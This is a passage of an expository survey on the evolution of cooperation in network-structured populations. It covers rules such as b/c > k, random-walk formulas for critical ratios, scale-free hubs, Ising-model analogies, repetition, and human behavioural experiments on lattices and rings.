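Some changes also have zero probability in the coalition ring, but here the reason is that players never accept a joint move that would lower either partner's payoff, and never start to cooperate when acting alone. A lone cooperator can become a defector in one step, but the reverse step is impossible, so the frequencies of the two moves cannot balance as they do under Blume's theorem. The nearest equivalent in an Ising chain is the zero-noise limit, where even a one-dimensional magnet can jump from one state to the other as its field changes sign.

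## How the shape of the network matters

Cooperators on different lattices can die out following the same power laws, but they do so at different payoffs, depending on which players are linked. For instance, connected triangles help cooperation survive among players who imitate their neighbours when noise is low. When payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, the number of neighbours matters more, and a short rule relates that number to the benefit and cost of cooperating.

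### Why fewer neighbours help

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues published the rule in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006). In the donation game, if every player has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k

Selection is said to favour cooperation if a single cooperator, appearing at a random place among N − 1 defectors, has a probability above 1/N of its strategy spreading to the whole population. The probability would be exactly 1/N if payoffs made no difference. In a population of 100 the threshold is 1%, so selection can favour cooperation even if most lone cooperators fail.

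The derivation assumes a population much larger than k and two further conditions:

- Selection is weak, so the game adds or subtracts only a little from each player's baseline fitness. This corresponds to very high noise.
- Players update by the death-birth rule. A random player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. In a social setting, a random player drops a strategy and adopts a neighbour's, with some preference for neighbours who earn more.

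When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, each has k − 1 other neighbours. Strategies spread between neighbours, so cooperators tend to live near cooperators. Using a pair approximation, Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that the competing cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, which gives it an extra b. The cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its expected payoff is higher than the defector's if b exceeds kc.

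On a long chain we can check this by hand. Suppose a run of cooperators meets a run of defectors:

| Who dies | Competing cooperator earns | Competing defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| The first defector | b − 2c | 0 |
| The last cooperator | 2b − 2c | b |

In both rows the cooperator does better if b is more than 2c, and a player on a chain has two neighbours.

The order of birth and death matters. Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces with a chance proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. The border on the chain then moves only when one of the two players beside it replaces the other. The last cooperator earns b − 2c and the first defector earns b, so the defector has the advantage however large b is. The defector also has the advantage on other networks. The cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour elsewhere, but the defector benefits from the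 cooperator beside it, so the two receive equal benefits and only the cooperator bears a cost.

The Fermi rule also compares two neighbours directly. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) find in *Direct reciprocity on graphs* that under weak selection the rule has the same effect as birth-death updating, so it never favours cooperation in the donation game. This fits the square-lattice simulations of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators needed moderate noise to survive. Under another rule, in which players choose among their neighbours' strategies and their own in proportion to fitness, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k + 2.

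Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death-birth rule with a million runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500. Cooperators always needed b/c to be above k, and sometimes needed a little more, especially in the smaller population and on networks with unequal numbers of neighbours.

A rule that depends only on k, the number of neighbours, gives the same result for a lattice and a random network with the same k. This is reasonable for weak selection in large populations, but Segovia-Martin's comparison of the two networks showed that it fails when players always copy the highest earner.

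### A formula for any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) removes the requirement that every player have the same number of neighbours. It does this by tracing strategies back in time. Under death-birth updating, a player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the trail is a random walk along the links. Once the trails of two players meet, the players share an ancestor and therefore a strategy. The longer the trails take to meet, the less likely the two players are to have the same strategy.

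For weak selection, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

tₙ is the average number of ticks before two random walkers meet when they start at the two ends of a route of n random steps. The route begins at a player picked with probability proportional to their number of links. At every tick, one of the two walkers, picked at random, takes a step.

The formula compares a cooperator with a typical player two steps away, because the two compete for the same empty places. The cooperator always loses c, while the rival loses it only when it also cooperates, and t₂ measures this disadvantage. But the cooperator's neighbours are more likely to cooperate than the rival's neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator. The difference t₃ − t₁ measures this advantage, and cooperation wins if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂.

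The smallest network on which this can happen is a row of four players, numbered 1 to 4.

1. Start with walkers at 1 and 2. With probability 3/4 the next step brings them together, and with probability 1/4 the second walker moves to 3. Their meeting time is therefore 1 plus a quarter of the time for two walkers who start two places apart.
2. Similar equations for the other pairs give meeting times of 15/7 for 1 and 2, 23/7 for 2 and 3, 32/7 for players two places apart and 39/7 for the two ends.
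3. Averaging over the three links gives t₁ = 53/21.
4. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = 32/21. The same kind of average over three-step walks gives t₃ = 61/21.
5. The critical ratio is 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

The players have 1.5 neighbours on average, yet b must be more than four times c. On the other five connected networks of four players, no benefit is large enough.

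When everybody has k neighbours, the formula simplifies to

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

This ratio approaches k in a very large population. With k = 10, it is 12.25 for 100 players and about 10.4 for 500, which explains why the larger simulations agreed better with the simple rule. If each player is linked to at least half the population, selection cannot favour cooperation. The ratio may be negative, in which case selection can favour spite, where a player lowers their own payoff to harm others.

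Small changes to a network can greatly affect cooperation. In a star, one hub is linked to many outer players, who have no links to each other. A walk of one or three steps always ends at a player linked to the one where it started, so t₃ equals t₁ and cooperation never wins. Joining the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical ratio to 2.5. Joining the hubs of many large stars to each other lowers it to 1.5, below the average of two neighbours per player.

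Such cases seem to be rare. Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. It was positive for 71% of them, and in those networks it was always higher than the average number of neighbours. That average is only a rough guide to the critical ratio, because even two networks of six players with the same list of neighbour counts can have different critical ratios.

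Strong ties help cooperation most. If each player in a large population has five neighbours but interacts ten times as often with one of them as with each of the others, the critical ratio drops from 5 to about 1.9. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses an "effective degree" to express how many neighbours such players have in practice. In the 2016 paper's animal examples, networks of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses are dense enough to behave like well-mixed populations if every recorded association counts equally. Giving more weight to preferred companions makes cooperation possible.

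All these thresholds are for weak selection, and in simulations they remained accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by up to 2.5%. For selection of arbitrary strength, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. A low critical ratio is also a poor guide to how much selection helps cooperators once b/c exceeds it, and *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by this number alone.

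### Hubs that earn more

In Allen and colleagues' main model, each player's payoff is averaged over their links. If payoffs are added up instead, players with many links can earn far more than others, which makes a large difference under strong selection.

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that cooperation became dominant on scale-free networks across the whole range of temptation they studied. The number of players with k neighbours in such a network falls as a power of k, so most players have few links and a handful of hubs have very many. They grew their networks by adding players who were more likely to link to well-connected ones. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* describes the general finding as a significant increase in cooperators' survival when players have unequal numbers of links and payoffs determine fitness.

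Hubs can favour cooperation because a hub's earnings change when its neighbours copy it. Take the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and a hub with 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators. A cooperating hub earns 50. Neighbours with four links can earn at most 6, so they tend to copy the hub, which raises its earnings further. A defecting hub earns 75 at first, and its neighbours copy it too, but each one that switches to defection lowers its earnings by 1.5. Once only five of its neighbours cooperate, it earns 7.5 and is likely to copy a cooperating hub if it is linked to one. Santos and Pacheco found that cooperation declined when they weakened the correlations that network growth creates between linked players.

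This advantage depends on how the model counts payoffs. The table compares the cooperating hub with two defectors who have four links each:

| Player | Total | Average per link | Total if each link costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with 50 cooperating neighbours out of 100 | 50 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Defector with one cooperating neighbour | 1.5 | 0.375 | −0.9 |
| Defector with four cooperating neighbours | 6 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

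If payoffs are totalled, the hub beats both defectors. If they are averaged, a cooperator can never get more than 1, however many links it has, and the successful defector gets 1.5. If links are costly enough, the hub has the lowest payoff of the three, and players with few links become the ones worth copying. Naoki Masuda found in 2007 that even a fairly small cost per link can cancel the benefit of unequal networks. On a network where everybody has the same number of links, the cost would reduce all totals equally and leave the differences between them unchanged.

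The weak Prisoner's Dilemma especially favours hubs because, with P = S = 0, an extra link never lowers a player's total payoff. In the donation game, a cooperating hub loses c on every link, so its total payoff is positive only if more than a fraction c/b of its neighbours cooperate.

Allen and colleagues' random networks are consistent with this. Many had nodes with very unequal numbers of links, but with average payoffs, none had a lower positive threshold than a large regular network with the same average number of links. But their model also assumes weak selection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

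### What hubs do in a magnet

Hubs help magnets to stay ordered too. In mean-field theory, the Ising model with no field has a phase transition when the noise 1/β equals

J × (average of k²) / (average of k)

The fraction is the average number of neighbours of a player reached by following a random link. It can be large because many links lead to hubs. If 990 players have four neighbours and ten have 100, the average player has about five neighbours, but the player at the end of a random link has about 23 on average. One hub per hundred players therefore raises the mean-field threshold almost sixfold compared with a network where everybody has four neighbours.

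Szabó and Borsos review the Ising model on scale-free networks, where the number of players with k neighbours is proportional to 1/kᵛ. If v is above 5, the magnet behaves much as it does in mean-field theory, and m falls to zero with an exponent of 1/2. If v is between 3 and 5, the exponent is 1/(v − 3), so it depends on the network. If v is 3 or less, the fraction above grows without limit as the network grows, and an infinite magnet stays ordered at any noise level. A finite magnet loses its order at a noise level that increases with the logarithm of the number of spins.

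Random shortcuts help magnets stay ordered even without large hubs. Szabó and Borsos report that an ordinary ring has no transition at non-zero noise, but gains one when a small share of its links is replaced with random ones. With four neighbours per spin, the noise threshold is about 2.89J on a large random network, compared with 2.27J on the square lattice.

Imitators respond to shortcuts less consistently. In *Broken Symmetries, Information and Emergence*, Menon and Sinha (2025) simulate 16,384 players on a lattice, each with eight neighbours, who all update together by the Fermi rule. On the lattice, players keep switching between cooperation and defection. When Menon and Sinha move each link at random with a probability of 80%, everybody ends up cooperating. Segovia-Martin's random networks had the opposite effect over much of the range of T. The two studies used different update rules.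 Their networks also differed, because moving links at random gives some players more neighbours than others, while Segovia-Martin kept the number at eight.

Hubs in a magnet and hubs among imitators both add up contributions from many links and influence many neighbours in return, but their effects have different causes. A hub in a magnet holds its neighbours to whichever state they already share, up or down. A hub among imitators helps cooperation specifically, because it raises its neighbours' payoffs when it cooperates and lowers them when it defects.

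The magnet result also does not apply to logit players in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because their field is never zero and is strongest at the hubs. In the donation game with c = 1 and β = 0.1, a player with four neighbours cooperates in 40% of revisions, while a hub with 100 neighbours cooperates in about 1 in 22,000.

The contrast is sharper under weak selection. Allen and colleagues discuss an approximation in which the critical b/c equals the average number of neighbours that a random neighbour has. On a randomly linked network, this is the same fraction that sets the magnet's threshold. The hubs in the example above would therefore let a magnet withstand much more noise, but they would also require b to be about 23 times c for cooperators to succeed. Individual networks depart considerably from this approximation.

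### Tit-for-tat among imitators

The magnet result does apply if tit-for-tat replaces unconditional cooperation as the alternative to defection and the field is zero, as it is at w = 0.6 in the running example. Logit players on a very large scale-free network with v of 3 or less would then form a lasting majority for either tit-for-tat or defection at any level of noise.

Imitators can also combine the two mechanisms. In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, Szabó, Antal and colleagues simulated unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players on chains, square lattices and cubic lattices. A randomly chosen player compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy only if the neighbour earns more. The payoffs are those of the weak game, with T between 1 and 2. Tit-for-tat players and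 defectors earn nothing against each other, as if the first round did not count.

Without tit-for-tat, everybody ended up defecting, but a large population that included it eliminated its defectors. On a chain, four tit-for-tat players in a row are enough for the strategy to spread. Even if defectors convert the outer two, the inner two still earn 1 from each other, while the defectors beside them earn nothing from tit-for-tat or from other defectors, so the inner pair starts to spread. On a square lattice, a four-by-four block has the same effect.

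This success owes much to the payoffs. Tit-for-tat earns as much as defection against a defector and more against another tit-for-tat player, so between these two strategies the dilemma has almost disappeared. The more surprising result concerns attempts to enforce cooperation. In another version of the model, a player who comes up for revision must become an unconditional cooperator with some probability f. On the square lattice with T above 3/2, the outcomes were:

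- With f below 0.133, all three strategies coexist.
- With f above 0.133, tit-for-tat dies out, leaving cooperators and defectors.
- With a still larger f, only cooperators remain.

A small amount of forced cooperation preserves defectors who would otherwise have vanished. Where there are no defectors, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so they can accumulate in tit-for-tat territory. Defectors then invade the unconditional cooperators, and tit-for-tat players invade the defectors. Szabó and colleagues conclude that teaching people to reciprocate would work better than forcing some of them to cooperate. Both extinctions had an exponent of 0.57 ± 0.03, in agreement with directed percolation.

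### Do repetition and structure help each other?

Ohtsuki and Nowak studied the choice between tit-for-tat and permanent defection on large networks where everybody has k neighbours, without leaving out the first round. Players use the donation game, selection is weak, and the game continues with probability w. Their method gives these minimum values of b/c for w = 0.5 and k = 4:

| What b/c must achieve | Well-mixed | Fermi rule | Death-birth |
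|---|---|---|---|
| A few defectors cannot invade tit-for-tat | 2 | 2.33 | 1.63 |
| Tit-for-tat replaces defection more easily than the reverse | 3 | 3 | 1.86 |
| A lone tit-for-tat player has a better than neutral chance | 4 | 3.4 | 1.97 |
| Tit-for-tat gains ground however rare it is | Impossible | 5 | 2.33 |

Under death-birth updating, the network makes every condition easier to meet. Under the Fermi rule, it makes the first condition harder to meet, leaves the second unchanged and makes the others easier. In a well-mixed population, the second condition is the risk-dominance threshold, where the Ising field h is zero. Under the Fermi rule, the network strengthens whichever strategy this field favours.

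For death-birth updating, the second condition works out at

b/c > [2k − (k − 1)w] / [2 + (k − 1)w]

| w | Well-mixed | k = 10 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.13 |

The top row is the original rule, b/c > k. The threshold drops going down any column or across any row, so repetition and structure help each other. They are also partial substitutes, because each contributes less when the other is strong. When games are short, having only four neighbours greatly reduces the required benefit. At w = 0.9 the network makes little further difference, as Ohtsuki and Nowak note.

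Sun and colleagues separate the two contributions for a much wider range of strategies and for any network. Players imitate a neighbour with a probability that increases with the neighbour's average payoff, and very rarely try a random strategy. Under weak selection, cooperative moves are in the majority over the long run if

b/c > (Lτ + 1) / (τ + L)

The formula holds when its right-hand side is above 1. The network coefficient τ is the critical ratio for a one-round game, as in Allen and colleagues' formula. The indicator L depends on the strategies available, the continuation probability and the rate of mistakes, but not on the network. If L is infinite, repetition makes no difference and the threshold is τ. If τ is infinite, as it nearly is for a large well-mixed population, the threshold is L.

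When the only options are tit-for-tat and permanent defection, L equals (2 − w)/w, and putting τ = k into the formula gives Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition. The way the two contributions combine is easier to see in terms of cost. Let x = 1/L be the highest ratio of cost to benefit that repetition could support by itself, and y = 1/τ the highest that structure could support by itself. Together they support

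(x + y) / (1 + xy)

With w = 0.5 and k = 4, for example, x is 0.33 and y is 0.25, and the combination is 0.54, which is more than either alone but less than their sum. The combination can never exceed 1, the point at which the cost of cooperating equals the benefit. Velocities in special relativity combine by the same formula, so their total can never exceed the speed of light.

Sun and colleagues mostly give players larger sets of strategies. If these include every fixed rule for responding to the partner's last move, L is 5 for endless games without mistakes. If the rules can also take account of the player's own last move, L is about 2.2. With four neighbours, the thresholds are 2.3 and 1.6, compared with 4 for a single round. If players could choose only between tit-for-tat and permanent defection, L would be close to 1 in such long games. L is higher for the larger sets because they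 also include less useful rules, such as doing the opposite of what the partner did.

Repetition can also allow cooperation to win on networks that are too dense to support it by themselves. When 100 players are all linked to one another, τ is −99 and no benefit is large enough for cooperation to win in a single round. With L = 5, cooperation wins once b exceeds about 5.3c.

Mistakes make repetition less helpful. For fixed rules that respond only to the partner's last move, any mistakes raise L from 5 to infinity, so only the network still supports cooperation. Rules that also use the player's own last move tolerate a low rate of mistakes, but at higher rates L becomes negative and repetition does harm. Remembering more rounds lowers L if the game is likely to continue, but helps little in short games because there is too little history to remember. These results assume weak selection. In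 *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (2013), Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues simulated spatial populations with one round of memory and found that cooperation could dominate even in a severe Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Players who change their links

These models all keep links fixed, but people can also leave partners who treat them badly. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* lets players change their links as well as their strategies. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010), players either imitate a partner or adjust a tie at each step. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (2011) derives a threshold for cooperation in a network that newcomers constantly rebuild. Each newcomer copies an existing player's strategy and, with probability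 q, each of that player's links. For a large population of N players in which new strategies rarely arise, cooperation requires b/c to exceed (3 + 3ν + ν²)/(ν(2 + ν)), where ν = N(1 − q). The threshold is 2.3 at ν = 1 and 1.1 at ν = 10, but it grows without limit as newcomers copy links more faithfully and ν approaches 0. Unlike on a fixed network, the result is the same for death-birth and birth-death updating. The probability that two players are linked is proportional to 1/(1 + ν), so players have fewer neighbours when newcomers copy links less faithfully.

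## Experiments with people and with learning agents

Whether a network helps cooperation depends largely on how players revise their choices, so it matters which rule people use. Logit players would cooperate less than half the time on any network. Imitators would cooperate more where cooperators can cluster. People might instead be conditional cooperators, who respond to what their neighbours did in the last round, regardless of what those neighbours earned. In the usual experiment, players in some groups keep the same neighbours throughout, while players in other groups get new neighbours every round, which breaks up any clusters.

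### No benefit from fixed neighbours

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 biology students into groups of 16 and placed each student on a small lattice. Fifteen groups had fixed neighbours and ten had changing ones. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), used one larger lattice, close to Nowak and May's original design, and had the same people play with fixed neighbours, then changing ones, then fixed ones again. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used two networks at once, a lattice and a network on which some players had many more neighbours than others. In all three experiments, each person made one choice per round, which applied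 to all neighbours, and then saw what the neighbours had done and earned.

| | Traulsen and colleagues | Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 169 | 1,229 |
| Network | 4 × 4 lattices, four neighbours | 13 × 13 lattice, eight neighbours | 25 × 25 lattice, four neighbours; uneven network, 2 to 16 neighbours |
| T, R, P, S | 40, 30, 10 and 0 cents | 10, 7, 0 and 0 cents | 10, 7, 0 and 0 units |
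| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 25 | 47, later 58 | 51 |
| Rounds with changing neighbours | 25 | 60 | 59 |
| Cooperation with fixed neighbours | 70% at first, then falling | Over 50% at first, then about 20% | About 60% at first, then about 30% |

Fixed neighbours made no lasting difference in any of these experiments. Cooperation among the students with changing neighbours also started at about 70% and fell at the same pace. In the 2010 lattice experiment, cooperation stayed near 20% while neighbours changed. It rose to 32% when they became fixed again, but soon fell back. In the largest experiment, the curves for the two networks were almost identical, and people with many links cooperated about as often as people with few.

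These results count against the idea that people just copy their best-paid neighbour. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule on their own lattice with their own payoffs, cooperation always ended either at zero or close to 100%. The results are less of a problem for noisy imitation, which predicts that cooperators would die out under these conditions. On a lattice with four neighbours, the Fermi rule lets cooperators survive up to a temptation of about 1.07, whereas payoffs of 10 and 7 correspond to T = 1.43. The students' game is a donation game with 10 cents added to every payoff. Its b is only three times c, whereas cooperators in simulations of imitation on the same kind of lattice survived only when b was more than 48 times c. However, pure imitation cannot explain why 20% or 30% of choices remained cooperative.

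The uneven network also did not fully test whether hubs help cooperation. Players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link rather than in total, and averaging removes the advantage that lets a cooperating hub spread its strategy. The best-connected player also had only 16 neighbours.

### Why people switch

People often switch to a choice that none of their neighbours has just made. With fixed neighbours, students who had defected along with all four neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Those who had cooperated along with all four neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, though there were only 45 such cases. Players who only imitate their neighbours would never make either switch. Universal defection is therefore not an absorbing state for people. Some would start cooperating again at any level of temptation, which would blur a transition like directed percolation even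 in a very large population.

These switches also break up clusters. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who sometimes copy the neighbour with the highest payoff and otherwise choose at random. They set the rate of random choice from the data, in which 38% of choices initially did not fit copying, a share that fell by about 4% per round. Half of all random choices would match copying by chance, so the simulated players initially chose at random about 76% of the time. Cooperation rates were then almost the same with fixed and changing neighbours, as they had been among the students.

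The logit rule allows such switches but doesn't match other observed behaviour. First-round cooperation was 70%, above the rule's limit of one half. In the students' game, cooperating costs 40 cents a round whatever the four neighbours do, so the coupling J is zero and a logit player would cooperate equally often in every neighbourhood. But among the students, defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators did so 72% of the time.

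Grujić and colleagues found a pattern that fits better and named it moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected respond weakly to their neighbours and, if anything, cooperate less when more neighbours cooperate. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw the same pattern on both of their networks.

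In spin terms, a moody player has a positive coupling after cooperating and a zero or slightly negative one after defecting, whereas an Ising spin has the same coupling in both states. The payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0 give a negative coupling J, so logit players would cooperate less when more neighbours cooperate, regardless of their own previous move. In *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) recommend spin models as a familiar setting for physicists, but warn that people have more possible states than spins, even in a simplified description.

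People also differ from each other. In the first part of the 2010 lattice experiment, 125 of the 169 players were conditional cooperators, 41 always or mostly defected and three always or mostly cooperated. By the last part, there were 91 conditional cooperators, 69 defectors and nine cooperators. A model in which everyone follows the same moody rule predicts cooperation rates of 28% and 22% for the two parts, close to the observed rates, but it produces too few players who always or mostly defect or cooperate. An Ising model would need a different field for each player to represent these differences.

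Grujić and colleagues thought moody behaviour was a form of reciprocity, because their players responded to neighbours very differently once the neighbours changed every round. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the students' choices and found the same moody pattern whether neighbours were fixed or not. Each student had experienced only one of the two conditions, while the players on the larger lattice had spent 47 rounds with fixed neighbours before the shuffling began. Some of the difference may therefore come from what those players had learned.

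### Do people imitate at all?

About 75% of the students' choices matched what their best-paid neighbour had just done. This is weak evidence of imitation, because the best-paid neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating. To correct for this, the 2012 reanalysis kept each student's sequence of choices but moved the students to random places on the lattice, 10,000 times. The real data contained slightly but statistically significantly more apparent imitation than these shuffled versions. The same kind of test on the larger 2010 lattice found no significant difference.

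The students were also more likely to switch when a neighbour who had chosen differently earned much more. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi formula to these switches and got β = 1.2 per euro, or a noise K of about €0.83. This is roughly four times b − c, while the lattice simulations of the donation game used a tenth of b − c. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the fit uses the best-paid neighbour who chose differently rather than a random neighbour. Still, people seem far noisier than the simulated imitators. Traulsen and colleagues caution, however, that people respond too strongly to payoffs for weak-selection results always to apply.

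Such a fit cannot prove that people imitate, because payoffs and choices are correlated. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns much less than they do, and a conditional cooperator in that position would switch to defection without looking at anyone's earnings. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) separated the two explanations by hiding neighbours' payoffs in four of nine sessions, so that players saw only their neighbours' choices. The 144 participants, mostly students, played on 4 × 4 lattices for 50 rounds per session, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0.

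Cooperation began at about 50% and fell to between 30% and 40%, whether payoffs were visible or hidden. In the fitted model, players who earned the same as their neighbours switched about 29% of the time in both conditions, but players who were ten points behind switched about 35% of the time when payoffs were hidden and 44% when they were visible. Over half of the response to payoff differences therefore depended on seeing them. Grujić and Lenaerts note that this part of the response could be an emotional reaction to earning less than others rather than a deliberate attempt to copy a successful strategy.

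Imitation of this kind did not help cooperation. Defectors earned more than cooperators on average, so players who looked at payoffs mostly learned to defect. In a model that also accounted for the round, showing payoffs slightly reduced the chance of cooperating.

### Why conditional cooperation makes the network irrelevant

Grujić and Lenaerts also fitted a simple linear model of what makes a player cooperate. With payoffs hidden, it starts from a probability of 21.5%. Having cooperated in the last round adds 35.2 percentage points, and each neighbour who cooperated adds 2.7. A player's own last move thus matters about three times as much as the moves of all four neighbours together. (The model averages over the two moods, so it leaves out the difference in how cooperators and defectors respond to their neighbours.)

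Averaging this rule over the whole lattice gives the next round's cooperation rate:

next ρ = 0.215 + 0.352ρ + 4 × 0.027ρ

The cooperation rate stops changing at 0.215/0.538, or 40%. Showing payoffs lowers the starting probability by 3.8 points, and the rate then settles at 33%. Both figures are close to the observed rates, but this doesn't test the model, because its numbers were estimated from the same choices. More usefully, the equation doesn't include the cooperators' positions. A cooperator raises the probability that each of its four neighbours cooperates by 2.7 points, whether it is in the middle of a cluster or alone among defectors. In the model, clusters therefore give no advantage, and reshuffling the players doesn't change the cooperation rate.

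Under imitation, by contrast, a cooperator with many cooperating neighbours earns more and so is copied more often. Clustering among cooperators has a smaller effect on moody players. It matters because they respond to neighbours mainly after cooperating, but only if the clusters last.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reached the same conclusion for a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. It predicted the same cooperation rate on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues designed their large experiment partly to test this prediction, and found that it held. In the 2012 reanalysis of the students' choices, Grujić and colleagues simulated three rules with values fitted to the data: copying the neighbour with the highest payoff, the Fermi rule and moody conditional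 cooperation. Fixed neighbours helped cooperation only when players always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff and never chose at random, and the students did not play this way.

### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed because of their payoffs. Most of those experiments had not met Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule for death-birth updating, which requires b/c to exceed the number of neighbours k.

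Two experiments tested cooperation on rings, where each player had an equal number of neighbours on either side. In the first, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when the neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. This experiment covered every combination of two, four or six neighbours with b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour.

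Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, and kept falling in the other six. It also fell when b/c exceeded k but neighbours changed every round. Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c exceeded k and neighbours were fixed, and in that case defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

The fixed ring suggests which imitation rules could produce this. With two neighbours per player, death-birth updating favours cooperators when b/c exceeds 2, while the Fermi rule favours the defector bordering a cluster of cooperators. If players copy their highest-scoring neighbour, the cluster stays intact. With b = 60, the cooperator at the edge scores 40 points a round and the defector next to it scores 60, but the cooperator on its other side scores 100. The results therefore fit imitators who consider their whole neighbourhood,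 but not those who compare themselves with one neighbour at a time.

For a Prisoner's Dilemma that is not a donation game, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with the ratio

(R + T − S − P) / (T − R + P − S)

In the spin translation, this ratio is the altruistic coefficient a divided by the size of the field h. It compares what a player's cooperation gives a neighbour with what the player gives up by cooperating, averaged over the neighbour's two choices. Logit players respond only to their own loss, so a condition on this ratio makes sense only if people decide differently.

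The threshold of k applies to large populations. For smaller ones, Allen and colleagues' formula gives a higher requirement:

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours k | Actual ratio | Ratio required | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Falls |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Falls to 30–40% |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Falls to about 20% |
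| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Falls to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, two neighbours | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, four neighbours | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, other six combinations | About 24 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2.2, 5.5 or 10.9 | Falls |

(The stable and falling results for the rings are averages over the combinations in each class.)

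Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs to satisfy the condition and, based on the ring experiments, expected 45% to 60% cooperation. They observed less and suggested that the condition might need revision. The small size of their lattice largely resolves this apparent contradiction. With 16 players, each person is linked to more than a quarter of the others, which leaves little room for separate clusters, and the ratio of 5 is below the 7 required for a lattice of that size.

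The large lattice is harder to explain because its ratio is well above the requirement. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that their players were high-school students, who may have experimented more. Experimenting raises the required ratio. In the ring experiments, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k. With random switching at this rate, b/c would have to exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. More frequent switching could raise the requirement above 5.7.

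Too much experimentation is a plausible explanation, but it makes the condition difficult to test. On the rings where b/c did not exceed k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time, nearly three times as often as on the rings where it did. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may experiment more when they think cooperation is unlikely to succeed. The rate of random switching would then depend on the payoffs, whereas it is fixed in the theory. Unless researchers measure this rate separately, they could attribute almost any failure of the condition to experimentation.

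The ring experiments also do not prove that people imitate. Fixed neighbours can reciprocate, and a higher b/c also makes reciprocity easier to sustain. In a repeated donation game between two players, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability exceeds c/b. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in earlier experiments even though those also had fixed neighbours. But most of those experiments had lower ratios, so reciprocity would also have been weaker in them. After controlling for b/c, Rand and colleagues still find more last-round cooperation when b/c exceeds k, but the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

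They also mention an explanation that requires no imitation. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is more than the zero earned by a group of defectors exactly when b/c exceeds k. A player who cooperates as long as this does not leave them with less than zero would therefore follow the same condition. This would be conditional cooperation, since the player needs only one cooperating neighbour to continue. The network would matter in such a population because it determines who has that neighbour. The linear rule above has no such threshold, which may be why the network is irrelevant under that rule.

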